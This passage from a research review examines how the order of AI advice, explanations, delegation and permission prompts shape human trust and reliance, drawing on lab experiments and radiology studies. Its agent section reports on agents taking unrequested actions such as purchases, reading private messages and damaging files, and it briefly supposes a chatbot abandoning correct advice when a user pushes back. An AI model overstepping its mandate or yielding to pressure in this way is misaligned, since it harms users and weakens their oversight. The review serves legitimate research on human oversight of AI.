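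The explanation may not have caused all of the extra confidence. People also saw the puzzle again in the third stage, and no group saw it again without an explanation. Everyone got the answer before the explanation, so the experiment can't show what effect the explanation would have had if it had come first. The experiment also measured people's confidence in their own answers but not their trust in the AI, which is a different thing.

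Two follow-up experiments used AI-first flows that showed the answer and any supporting information at the same time. In the first, 100 students solved similar puzzles. They were right 24.6% of the time without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time with it. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's estimated probability for each option made no significant difference.

In the second, 80 students answered logic questions of the kind used in the US law school admission test. This time the form of support mattered a great deal. The AI was right about six of the ten questions in every group:

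| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations accepted more good advice and corrected more bad advice, although nothing forced them to think first. (The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one is probably a misprint.) Reported trust was 4.45 out of 5 with these explanations, 3.80 with the expert's explanations and 4.00 with probabilities, but the differences were not significant with 20 students per group.

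The researchers suggest that a written argument is easier to use when the question is also written. To check a paragraph about shapes, a student has to translate it back into an image. The two experiments also used different AI models, so the kind of task may not fully explain the difference.

Another experiment supports the idea that explanations help only people who can check them. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which 200 people used an AI's help to guess someone's profession from a short biography. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the decision was easy, but they became less effective as decisions got harder, and tended to increase overreliance when decisions were hardest. This might help explain why, in the dropout task, explanations raised trust only among people who had already studied the record and given an answer.

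### Adding something after the answer

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, used three similar stages to test six kinds of support. Each of the 108 participants made 20 decisions about meals for people with diabetes. For each decision, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw it again with one addition. Depending on the group, the addition was a written explanation, a visual explanation, confidence figures, a request to rate their own and the AI's confidence, questions to think about, or a chart comparing the AI's past performance with their own.

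The second stage shows how people treated a bare answer. The AI was right in 1,674 of the 2,160 decisions, or 77.5%. The published counts show what happened to people's first answers:

| AI's answer | First answer | Decisions | Right after seeing the AI's answer | Wrong after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,193 | 1,131 | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | 481 | 200 | 281 |
| Wrong | Right | 203 | 109 | 94 |
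| Wrong | Wrong | 283 | 19 | 264 |

People corrected 42% of their mistakes when the AI's advice was right and abandoned 46% of their correct answers when it was wrong, so they followed it about as readily in both cases. Their accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 67.5%, about ten points below the AI's. They were far more willing to change their minds than the dermatologists described earlier, but much worse at choosing when to do so.

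The effects of the third stage are harder to determine because the paper contradicts itself about several of the additions. It consistently reports a significant gain in accuracy only for the AI's confidence figure.

Average reported trust was 0.2 to 0.8 points lower after the task than before it in all six groups, but only one drop was statistically significant (p = 0.032). That drop is linked to the AI's questions in the paper's text but to the performance chart in the results table, and the two groups' figures appear to be swapped. In another comparison in the paper, people who got questions had less trust and comfort than people who saw the chart, so the questions seem the more likely cause.

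Even if the label were clear, the evidence would be weak. Each group had only 18 people, and six such tests would have about an 18% chance of producing at least one result this strong even if nothing had changed. Chen and colleagues also measured trust only before and after the whole task, so the drop could be a reaction to the AI's mistakes rather than to the additions, especially since trust fell in every group.

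### Questions and conversations

A question leaves part of the reasoning to the person, so it may be harder to skim than an explanation. Whether it helps could depend on its content.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question with 214 people who were checking an AI's work on writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it, and rated how ready the work was to use. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. After the first rating, one group had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of the plan. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither. Everyone then rated the work again and gave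 written feedback.

People who thought about assumptions missed these errors least often, and people who thought about "what if" missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. The experiment suggests that some questions work better than others, but it doesn't suggest that asking questions is better than asking none.

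After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the researchers found that the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with assumption questions as with no questions, which is the opposite of the pattern in the raw results. The adjusted analysis also made people appear more accurate on the flawed drafts, when they were actually less accurate. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally treated accurate feedback as inaccurate, but the published results aren't enough to tell whether it did.

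Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although those who answered them overlooked the most errors. Both kinds of question may have had less effect because they appeared after participants had read and judged the draft. A question about the plan might be more effective if it came before the draft.

In a conversation with a chatbot, the order of information depends on what the person asks, so two people using the same chatbot can go through different flows. An adviser might start by asking the chatbot whether a student will drop out, which creates an AI-first flow. She might instead give her own opinion and ask what is wrong with it, which is closer to a human-first flow. Or she might ask about the student's grades and finances and never ask for a prediction.

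Conversations with a chatbot are hard to compare because people choose the order in which they get the answer, reasons and evidence, just as they choose when to ask in an on-request flow. Researchers could avoid this by controlling how the conversation starts. One version of the chatbot could give its recommendation in the first reply, and another could ask for the person's opinion first.

A chatbot's replies also depend on what the person has said. A fixed explanation is the same for everyone who sees the case, but if the adviser tells a chatbot why she expects the student to stay, it can respond to her reasons. This might help her find a flaw in her thinking. If the chatbot is wrong, however, each objection she raises may produce another argument for the wrong answer.

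A chatbot might drop a correct recommendation because the user disagreed. The two would then agree even though the user hadn't relied on the AI. Agreement rate and weight of advice measure reliance only if the advice stays the same, so a study of conversations needs to record the AI's first recommendation as well as its last. It also needs cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, to show whether pushing back leads people towards the right answer or away from it.

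### When the person contributes first

People can also take part before the AI makes its recommendation, without giving their own answer. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, asked 28 people to identify uncommon birds with an AI's help. The participants knew very little about birds, naming an average of 0.8 out of five in a test beforehand.

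Each person used three versions of the system, with eight pictures in each. In the simplest version, they looked at the bird and clicked a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they first described at least three features, such as the colour of the wings. In the third, the AI proposed which features to describe. The descriptions had no effect on the AI's suggestions, which the researchers had fixed in advance. In each version, five of the eight suggestions were right.

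People accepted 34% of the suggestions in the simplest version, 50% when they chose which features to describe, and 48% when the AI guided them. They also decided faster after giving a description and had a more positive view of the AI and of working with it.

They did not become better at recognising good advice. When they chose the features themselves, they accepted 51% of the right suggestions and 49% of the wrong ones. When the AI guided them, they accepted 47% and 50%. Compared with the simplest version, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion roughly doubled in both cases, although the increase was statistically significant only when the AI guided the description. Accepting a suggestion meant answering "yes" when asked whether they agreed with it. Almost all the other answers were "not sure", so contributing mainly led people to answer "yes" instead of "not sure".

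The AI ignored the descriptions, so these effects must have come from the experience of taking part, as with a placebo. People may have felt that the suggestion was partly their own work. A real system that used the descriptions might give better suggestions, but people could also trust it more than its accuracy justified. To separate the effect of better suggestions from the effect of taking part, researchers could compare the system with a version that collects the same input and ignores it.

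Describing a bird also differs from giving a first answer. Someone who has already written "sparrow" has an answer to defend when the AI suggests "finch". Someone who has only described the wings does not, and may see any plausible suggestion as the result of their description. So although the person goes first in both cases, the human-first flow may reduce agreement with the AI, while early input may increase it.

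Zhang proposes a more substantial role for the person, based on research with airline pilots. Pilots sometimes have to choose a new airport during a flight, for example because of bad weather. A conventional system would recommend an airport and explain why. The crew would then have to check the recommendation as well as make the decision, when they might already be very busy. The pilots said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they also didn't want to have to question every recommendation, because they thought such a system would be more of a burden than a help.

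Zhang therefore argues that AI should support the steps that lead to a decision. For instance, a system could track conditions at nearby airports while the crew narrows down the choice. He concludes that recommendations can still be useful but should come towards the end of the process. By then, the pilots have their own reasons to compare them with, as people do in a human-first flow, but they haven't had to record a formal answer.

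His evidence for this approach comes mostly from small qualitative studies of pilots, beginning with interviews with four. These studies are good for finding out why a design might fail in a cockpit, but they can't show how much the order of support changes trust or reliance.

### When the AI's mistakes come

People usually see many recommendations, so the order of right and wrong advice across a session may also affect their trust. If there is a first-impression effect, early experience carries extra weight, and trust may never fully recover from a bad start. A recency effect would instead give extra weight to the latest experience, so a mistake at the end would damage trust the most.

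The flow could affect how long a first impression lasts. In an AI-first flow, someone who distrusts the AI after an early mistake still sees all its later advice and may change their mind. In an on-request flow, they may stop asking and never find out that the AI improved.

Studies with robots have supported both predictions. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, cite one in which failures at the end of a task reduced trust most and another in which severe errors at the beginning did more harm. In their own experiment, 364 people looked through 14 images that an AI had classified, imagining that they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful content. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm. The false alarm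 was either mild or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image. Trust averaged 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. The severity of a late mistake made a bigger difference. Trust averaged 3.35 after a mild one and 2.72 after a severe one. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

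Freel and colleagues conclude that severe errors late in a session are especially damaging when the stakes are high. In the military setting, trust was significantly lower after a severe final mistake than after a mild mistake at any point or no mistake at all. But they report no significant difference between a severe mistake at the end and the same mistake at the beginning, which is the crucial comparison for timing. The interaction between timing and severity was also not significant (p = 0.08) once they left out the groups that saw no mistakes. The social media groups did not differ significantly from each other, but with only about 23 people in each group, that doesn't show that the two settings differ.

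A late mistake could lower trust because it is fresher in people's minds, or because the AI may have had no chance to make up for it with correct answers. Some participants who saw an early mistake said their opinion improved as the correct answers accumulated. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by waiting before asking about trust. If a late mistake lowers trust only because it is fresh, the effect should fade during the wait, even if people see no more of the AI's work.

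Reliance can also change over a session. Zhang reports an experiment in which 47 people judged 50 short biographies with an AI's help. As they went on, they decided faster, agreed with the AI more and accepted more of its wrong answers. The same thing happened when they did the task in ten short sessions with breaks of at least an hour, so tiredness from one long session is unlikely to be the whole explanation. More people may therefore accept an AI's mistake in the forty-fifth case than the same mistake in the fifth.

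Experiments that compare flows need to account for when the AI makes its mistakes. If one group sees most of them early and the other sees them late, part of any difference in trust or overreliance would come from the timing of the mistakes rather than the flow. The gap between early and late mistakes in the image experiment was only 0.10 points, but that is as large as the overall difference between the AI-first and human-first flows in the dropout experiment.

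Using the same fixed order for both groups removes this bias, but the flow may also change how people's reliance develops over time. Giving an initial answer every time could keep them alert for longer, or tire them sooner because it takes more effort. If all the mistakes come early, the experiment may miss a difference that appears only later.

Randomising the position of the AI's mistakes separately for each participant deals with both problems on average. But a typical experiment has only a few mistakes, and in a small sample they can easily bunch together by chance. It is safer to make each mistake appear equally often near the beginning, middle and end of the session in every flow. Researchers can then test whether the effect of the flow changes over the session. They should also vary which cases the AI gets wrong, since a late mistake on a difficult case might otherwise look like an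 effect of timing.

The last case before a trust questionnaire needs particular care. In the first experiment with simulated criminal cases, the AI made its only mistake in the last case, just before participants rated their trust again. Both flows used the same case order, so the comparison was fair, but the ratings might have been different if the mistake had come first.

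## How does trust change when the AI acts and the person approves or delegates?

In the flows described so far, the AI gives advice and the person acts on it. An AI agent can also act itself, for instance by booking a flight or deleting a file. The person then approves its actions, stops them or delegates the whole task. In one experiment, varying how much people took part in an agent's work had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted it. What people let an agent do varies far more than their reported trust, but they approve and delegate for many reasons besides trust.

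### From advice to action

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the ten levels of automation usually used to describe these arrangements. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The table applies four arrangements from this scale to a university system that looks for students who need tutoring.

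| Arrangement | What happens | Level | If the adviser does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI proposes and the person decides | The system recommends tutoring, and the adviser arranges it or doesn't | 4 | The student gets no tutoring |
| The AI acts once approved | The system enrols the student when the adviser clicks "approve" | 5 | The student gets no tutoring |
| The AI acts unless stopped | The system enrols the student after two days unless the adviser objects | 6 | The system enrols the student |
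| The person hands over the task unseen | The adviser lets the system decide before she knows what it will do | 7 or higher | The system's decision stands |

Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguish four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another. The tutoring system gathers and analyses the same data in every row, and only the last two functions move between the person and the system.

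Doing nothing lets an action go ahead under a veto but holds it up under approval, so the same behaviour can look like different amounts of trust. Suppose the system proposes tutoring for 100 students, and the adviser looks at 40 of the cases and rejects two. With a veto, the system enrols 98 students. If it needs her approval, it enrols 38, and the 60 she didn't look at wait. Someone who counted each enrolment as a sign of trust would conclude that she trusts the veto system far more, although she looked at the same cases and made the same judgements.

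### Delegation as a test of trust

A person who agrees with an answer on the screen may have checked it or reached the same answer alone, and neither requires much trust. Someone who delegates the decision before seeing the answer has nothing to check and accepts the risk that the AI will make a mistake they would have caught. Delegation is therefore a stricter test of trust, and it fits Lee and See's definition, which requires uncertainty and vulnerability.

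In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) compare "demonstrated trust", which people show through their actions, with "perceived trust", which they report. They asked 360 people in the United States and Britain to judge whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous, with help from an AI that was about 80% accurate. Participants first practised on five mushrooms and saw the AI's predictions. Half could change a mushroom's features and watch the AI's estimate change, while the others saw a fixed explanation. For each of 20 new mushrooms, they then either answered themselves or left the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. A correct decision earned 15 points, and a mistake lost 10 points in one group and 25 in the other.

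People delegated only 35% of the decisions. They were wrong about 44.8% of the mushrooms they judged themselves, while the AI was wrong about 19.7% of those they delegated. With the smaller penalty, the average decision was worth:

delegating: 0.80 × 15 − 0.20 × 10 = 10 points

deciding alone: 0.55 × 15 − 0.45 × 10 = 3.8 points

With the larger penalty, delegating was worth 7 points, while deciding alone lost about 3. People therefore gave up between 6 and 10 points each time they decided for themselves. Nearly nine in ten had said they knew little or nothing about mushrooms. Neither the size of the penalty nor the type of explanation significantly changed how much they delegated.

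By the end, most participants said they tended to trust the AI, although they had mostly not let it decide. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that perceived and demonstrated trust are fundamentally different. The two were only weakly related. The published test statistics imply that, after accounting for the experimental conditions, delegation explained about 1% of the remaining variance in final reported trust.

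Delegation isn't purely a measure of trust either, because it also depends on how confident people are in their own ability. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time, a novice is right 50% of the time, and both correctly believe that an AI is right 80% of the time. The expert should never delegate and the novice always should, even though they trust the AI equally. A low delegation rate can reflect distrust of the AI or overconfidence, and the mushroom results seem to reflect overconfidence at least in part.

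The flow also affected what people could learn about the AI. Participants who made a decision themselves found out whether they were right, but didn't see what the AI would have answered, so someone who never delegated got no new evidence about the AI after the five practice cases.

### Does control over the result build trust?

Letting people adjust the result can make them more willing to hand over a task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants chose between an imperfect algorithm's forecasts and their own. They chose the algorithm considerably more often if they could modify its forecasts, even when they could make only small changes. The size of the permitted change made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control rather than a lot of it. Those who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process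 and more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were.

People can intervene at more points with an agent than with a forecast. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The six tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. In the planning stage, participants either accepted the plan as it was or could add, delete, edit and split steps. In the execution stage, the assistant either ran automatically or stopped before each action so participants could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. Combining the two factors gave four conditions.

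Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 involved in execution changed or commented on an action. Yet involvement in either stage had no significant effect on scores on any of the four trust scales that participants filled in afterwards.

For each task, He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. They called trust calibrated if a person trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one.

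| Planning | Execution | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct results, all tasks | Correct results, alarm | Correct results, trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | 51% | 54% | 95% | 6% |
| Automatic | With the user | 50% | 53% | 89% | 23% |
| With the user | Automatic | 50% | 47% | 75% | 3% |
| With the user | With the user | 50% | 56% | 82% | 22% |

The 50% in the third column is what a person would score by trusting every plan, since three of the six original plans were flawless and three were flawed. Participants came close to doing that. When they couldn't edit the plans, between 81% and 97% trusted each flawless plan, but only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed one. Editing didn't make people noticeably more critical, though He and colleagues had expected it to work like debugging.

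Involvement helped when there was a mistake that people could fix. The trip plan was sound, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who checked each action sometimes corrected it. The alarm plan was already right, and editing it made the results worse. Editing slightly lowered the quality of the plans on average, and it made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

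The results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, who measured whether people chose to use an algorithm. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to use the assistant, so control might have persuaded some reluctant people to accept it without changing the ratings given by people already using it. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date. But people may have even more trouble spotting a flawed plan when a better model writes it.

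### What leads people to hand over a task

People who use one assistant for many kinds of work must decide how much of each kind to delegate. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied this with 240 people in the United States. They gave participants ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and the content of pictures, in random order. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Before each question, participants chose to answer it themselves or let the AI answer for them. Afterwards they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, whether or not they had delegated, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

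People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy carried over from one task to the next. When someone's estimate was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the other. Good experiences with an agent that sorts email may therefore make someone more willing to let it handle payments.

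Within a task, people learned too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner who uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence:

ideal change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of answers seen so far in the task, and n is how many answers' worth of evidence the person's starting belief counts for. If someone starts at 60% with n = 10 and the AI gets the first question wrong, their belief should drop by 0.6 / 11, or about 5.5 points. Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribes.

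When Biswas and colleagues analysed belief in the AI and self-confidence together, an extra 10 points of belief in the AI predicted about 21% higher odds of delegating, and an extra 10 points of self-confidence predicted about 14% lower odds. They call beliefs the dominant driver, but the two effects are close enough that the difference could be chance. Their design also ties each level of AI accuracy to one task, so it can't show whether people would have treated grammar questions differently had the AI been good at them.

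Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed delegation among experts with something to win. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. In one kind of question, a moderator read out clues that became steadily easier, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. If the answer was wrong, the team lost points and none of its members could answer that question again. In this flow, an AI could act without asking unless its team had "muted" it, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game.

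An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team muted it. In one case, an agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

Muting the AI helped eight of the nine teams. Gor and colleagues estimate that these teams gained 79% of the points available from a perfect muting strategy, though they timed only 9% of their decisions ideally. They muted too late 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time, but the early decisions were further off, averaging nearly ten questions before the best moment. Late muting is consistent with the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found. Some of it was unavoidable, however, because the perfect strategy requires knowing in advance which questions the AI will get wrong.

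The same teams also used a human-first flow on a second kind of question. They agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, including any they had muted, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, slightly above the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two suggestions. When they had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

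The contrast suggests that people can refuse to let an AI act for them and still value its advice. But the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the flow, because the two kinds of question had different rules and penalties, and the teams chose when to mute. Gor and colleagues did not collect trust ratings.

### What approval does and doesn't measure

Many agents ask for permission before they act. People may approve an action because they trust the agent, because they have read the request and found it harmless, or because they want the prompt to go away, so approval does not necessarily indicate trust.

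*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three approval flows among people who don't work in software. All 113 participants supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Their instructions required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. In the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions and asked the person only about the doubtful ones. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

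| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time on permissions (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action. Their approval rate was high partly because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts. But the share of actions blocked, which includes those stopped by "never" rules, was still the lowest of the three. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this.

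Showing people fewer, better-chosen prompts didn't make them more critical. With automated review, seven of the ten prompts were about unrequested actions, compared with seven of 18 when people had to approve every action, yet people were no more likely to refuse the unrequested actions.

Participants reported high control in all three groups. People with standing rules, whose agent did more than they had asked, did not differ reliably from the other groups on control, effort, understanding or predictability. The groups weren't fully randomised, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to standing rules. The label "unrequested" is also debatable for some actions, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which at least 84% of those asked in every group approved. Excluding that call, people with standing rules approved 61% of unrequested actions when asked, compared with 32% in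 the group asked to approve every action.

A much larger test found even weaker resistance. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

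Habit is a better explanation than trust in the agent, which probably didn't triple during those sessions. But the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who worked fastest and read least. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check would block harmless ones.

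The content of a prompt may matter as much as how often it appears. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans are easier to judge than lines of code, and people may also reject them because they have changed their minds about what they want. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common prompts, which show a raw command on a single line, give people the least information. Timing may matter too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task rather than only at the end.

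A 97% approval rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the agent asked to do. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%, but a careless user might too. The agreement rate in an AI-first flow has the same weakness.

### How approval habits change with experience

In field data, people gave coding agents more freedom as they gained experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

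Many users therefore seem to move from approving actions before the agent takes them to letting it act unless they stop it. Anthropic describes this as users gradually building trust in the agent and changing how they supervise it. The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users are still paying attention, but it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

Developers give reasons besides trust for approving an agent's requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee said that approving each step defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 57.0% were more willing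 to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Isolation limits the damage an agent can do, so people can approve more requests without trusting the agent more.

The rise from 20% to 40% could have happened without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose that 100 people start using an agent, all equally often, and that 20 of them always let it run freely while 80 never do. If all of the first 20 keep using it but only 30 of the others do, the share of sessions without manual approval rises from 20% to 40%. Anthropic did not follow a fixed group of users to rule this out. Its user base was also growing quickly, and the product was improving over the same months. Manual approval was the default at the time, so new users may just not have changed the setting yet.

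Observational data cannot isolate the effect of the interaction flow on trust, because people choose a flow partly based on how much they already trust the agent, what they are working on and how much damage a mistake could do. If flow and trust are correlated, the flow could be affecting trust, trust could be affecting the choice of flow, or something else could be affecting both.

Incident reports have the same weakness, and they also leave out sessions where nothing went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that 80 involved actions the user had set the agent to approve automatically. Prompts with too little information played a part in 31 reports, some of which were also among the 80. These counts can't show which setting was riskier without the number of trouble-free sessions that used each one.

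Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Manual approval may have been less safe, or some users may have chosen it for their riskiest work. In August 2026 the company began making the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. If it had first changed the default for a random half of these users, it could have measured the flow's effect on approvals and harm, though it would still have had to ask users about their trust.

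## Do clinicians respond to the order of advice as lay participants do?

Clinicians respond to the order of advice only partly as lay participants do. In two experiments on reading images, clinicians gave up their first answers far less often than lay participants do. Doctors who discussed written cases with a language model were much more willing to revise theirs. The order of advice has no consistent effect on clinicians' accuracy, and researchers have rarely asked clinicians how much they trust the AI in each flow.

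### Why so much of the evidence comes from diagnosis

Diagnosis suits experiments on interaction flows because professionals make the same kind of judgement many times a day, hospitals keep old cases, and there is often a correct answer to check against. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 88 were about diagnosis. In 42 of these, clinicians interpreted cases with and without AI, a format researchers can adapt to compare two flows. Only 57 of the 140 studies measured trust, 41 of them by asking people to report their own.

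Imaging has two main reading protocols. In concurrent reading, an AI-first flow, the AI's output is on the screen while the radiologist reads the scan. In sequential reading, a human-first flow, the output appears only after the radiologist has recorded a diagnosis. *Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, lists seven other names for the human-first flow, including "silent" and "update".

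Some protocols tell radiologists to look at the AI's output before the scan. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers had to examine the AI's marks before the original brain images. The researchers called this using the AI as "first reader".

A "second reader" can be software or a person. In breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an arrangement in which the second radiologist could see marks made by the first reader, either a colleague or an AI. When the marks came from the AI, the flow was AI-first. For half of the cases, the radiologists didn't know whether a person or the AI had made the marks.

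### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two protocols among radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI estimated how likely each finding was and flagged it if the estimate was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the estimates and flags from the start. The other eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses.

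The researchers used the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists to decide which findings were present. They deliberately chose many X-rays on which those radiologists had disagreed.

| Outcome | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
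| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, clearest types of finding | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |
| Average time per image (seconds) | 189 | 191 |

Overall agreement and accuracy are less informative than they look because only about 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who marked nothing would have been 93% accurate and would have matched the AI 89% of the time. The flagged findings are a better test. As anchoring predicts, radiologists accepted more of them in the AI-first flow and were less accurate in that flow when the AI was wrong.

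Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings just below the 60% threshold with findings just above it. In the AI-first flow, radiologists marked 20% of those just below as present and 48% of those just above. In the human-first flow, the figures were 25% and 40%. The larger jump in the AI-first flow suggests that the flag swayed radiologists. But part of the jump probably reflects the findings themselves, because the human-first radiologists, who hardly ever changed their answers, also showed a jump.

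The clinicians changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that initially differed from the AI's. Their reluctance to change led to more errors. Their final diagnoses differed from the AI's on about 11% of findings. Since they were wrong on 10% of all findings and the AI on 6%, the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of those disagreements.

The flow also affected when radiologists said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. If they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 11% of the time in the AI-first flow and 6% in the human-first flow. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. If both the radiologist and the AI identified a finding, radiologists wanted a second opinion less often in the AI-first flow (1%) than in the human-first flow (3%). Fogliato and colleagues take this as a sign that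 the AI-first group gave the AI's output more weight. But some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals could have had a large influence on these percentages.

The experiment had no direct question about trust. The closest measures were of the AI's usefulness, which the AI-first group rated higher. On a seven-point scale, their average rating for whether the AI made them faster was 4.2, compared with 2.5 in the human-first group. The gap between the groups in how often the AI seemed useful grew from less than 10 percentage points in the first five images to as much as 30 in the last five.

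Usefulness differs from trust, though, because a radiologist who has already made a diagnosis may trust an AI that confirms it and still feel that it added nothing. If the AI disagrees, she has to reopen a case she thought she had finished. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that this interruption explains why the human-first group was less satisfied.

### What can a sample of 19 show?

More than 25,000 judgements came from only 19 radiologists. If one of the eight in the human-first group was unusually sceptical of AI, that scepticism would affect 1,320 judgements. Having the same radiologists judge more X-rays wouldn't solve this problem.

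Before analysing the data, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement. They found a significant difference in overall agreement (p = 0.04), but with a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. The six-point difference in accepted flags is less certain. Its rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from 2 points lower in the AI-first flow to 14 points higher. The difference in how often the AI seemed useful was not significant (p = 0.11).

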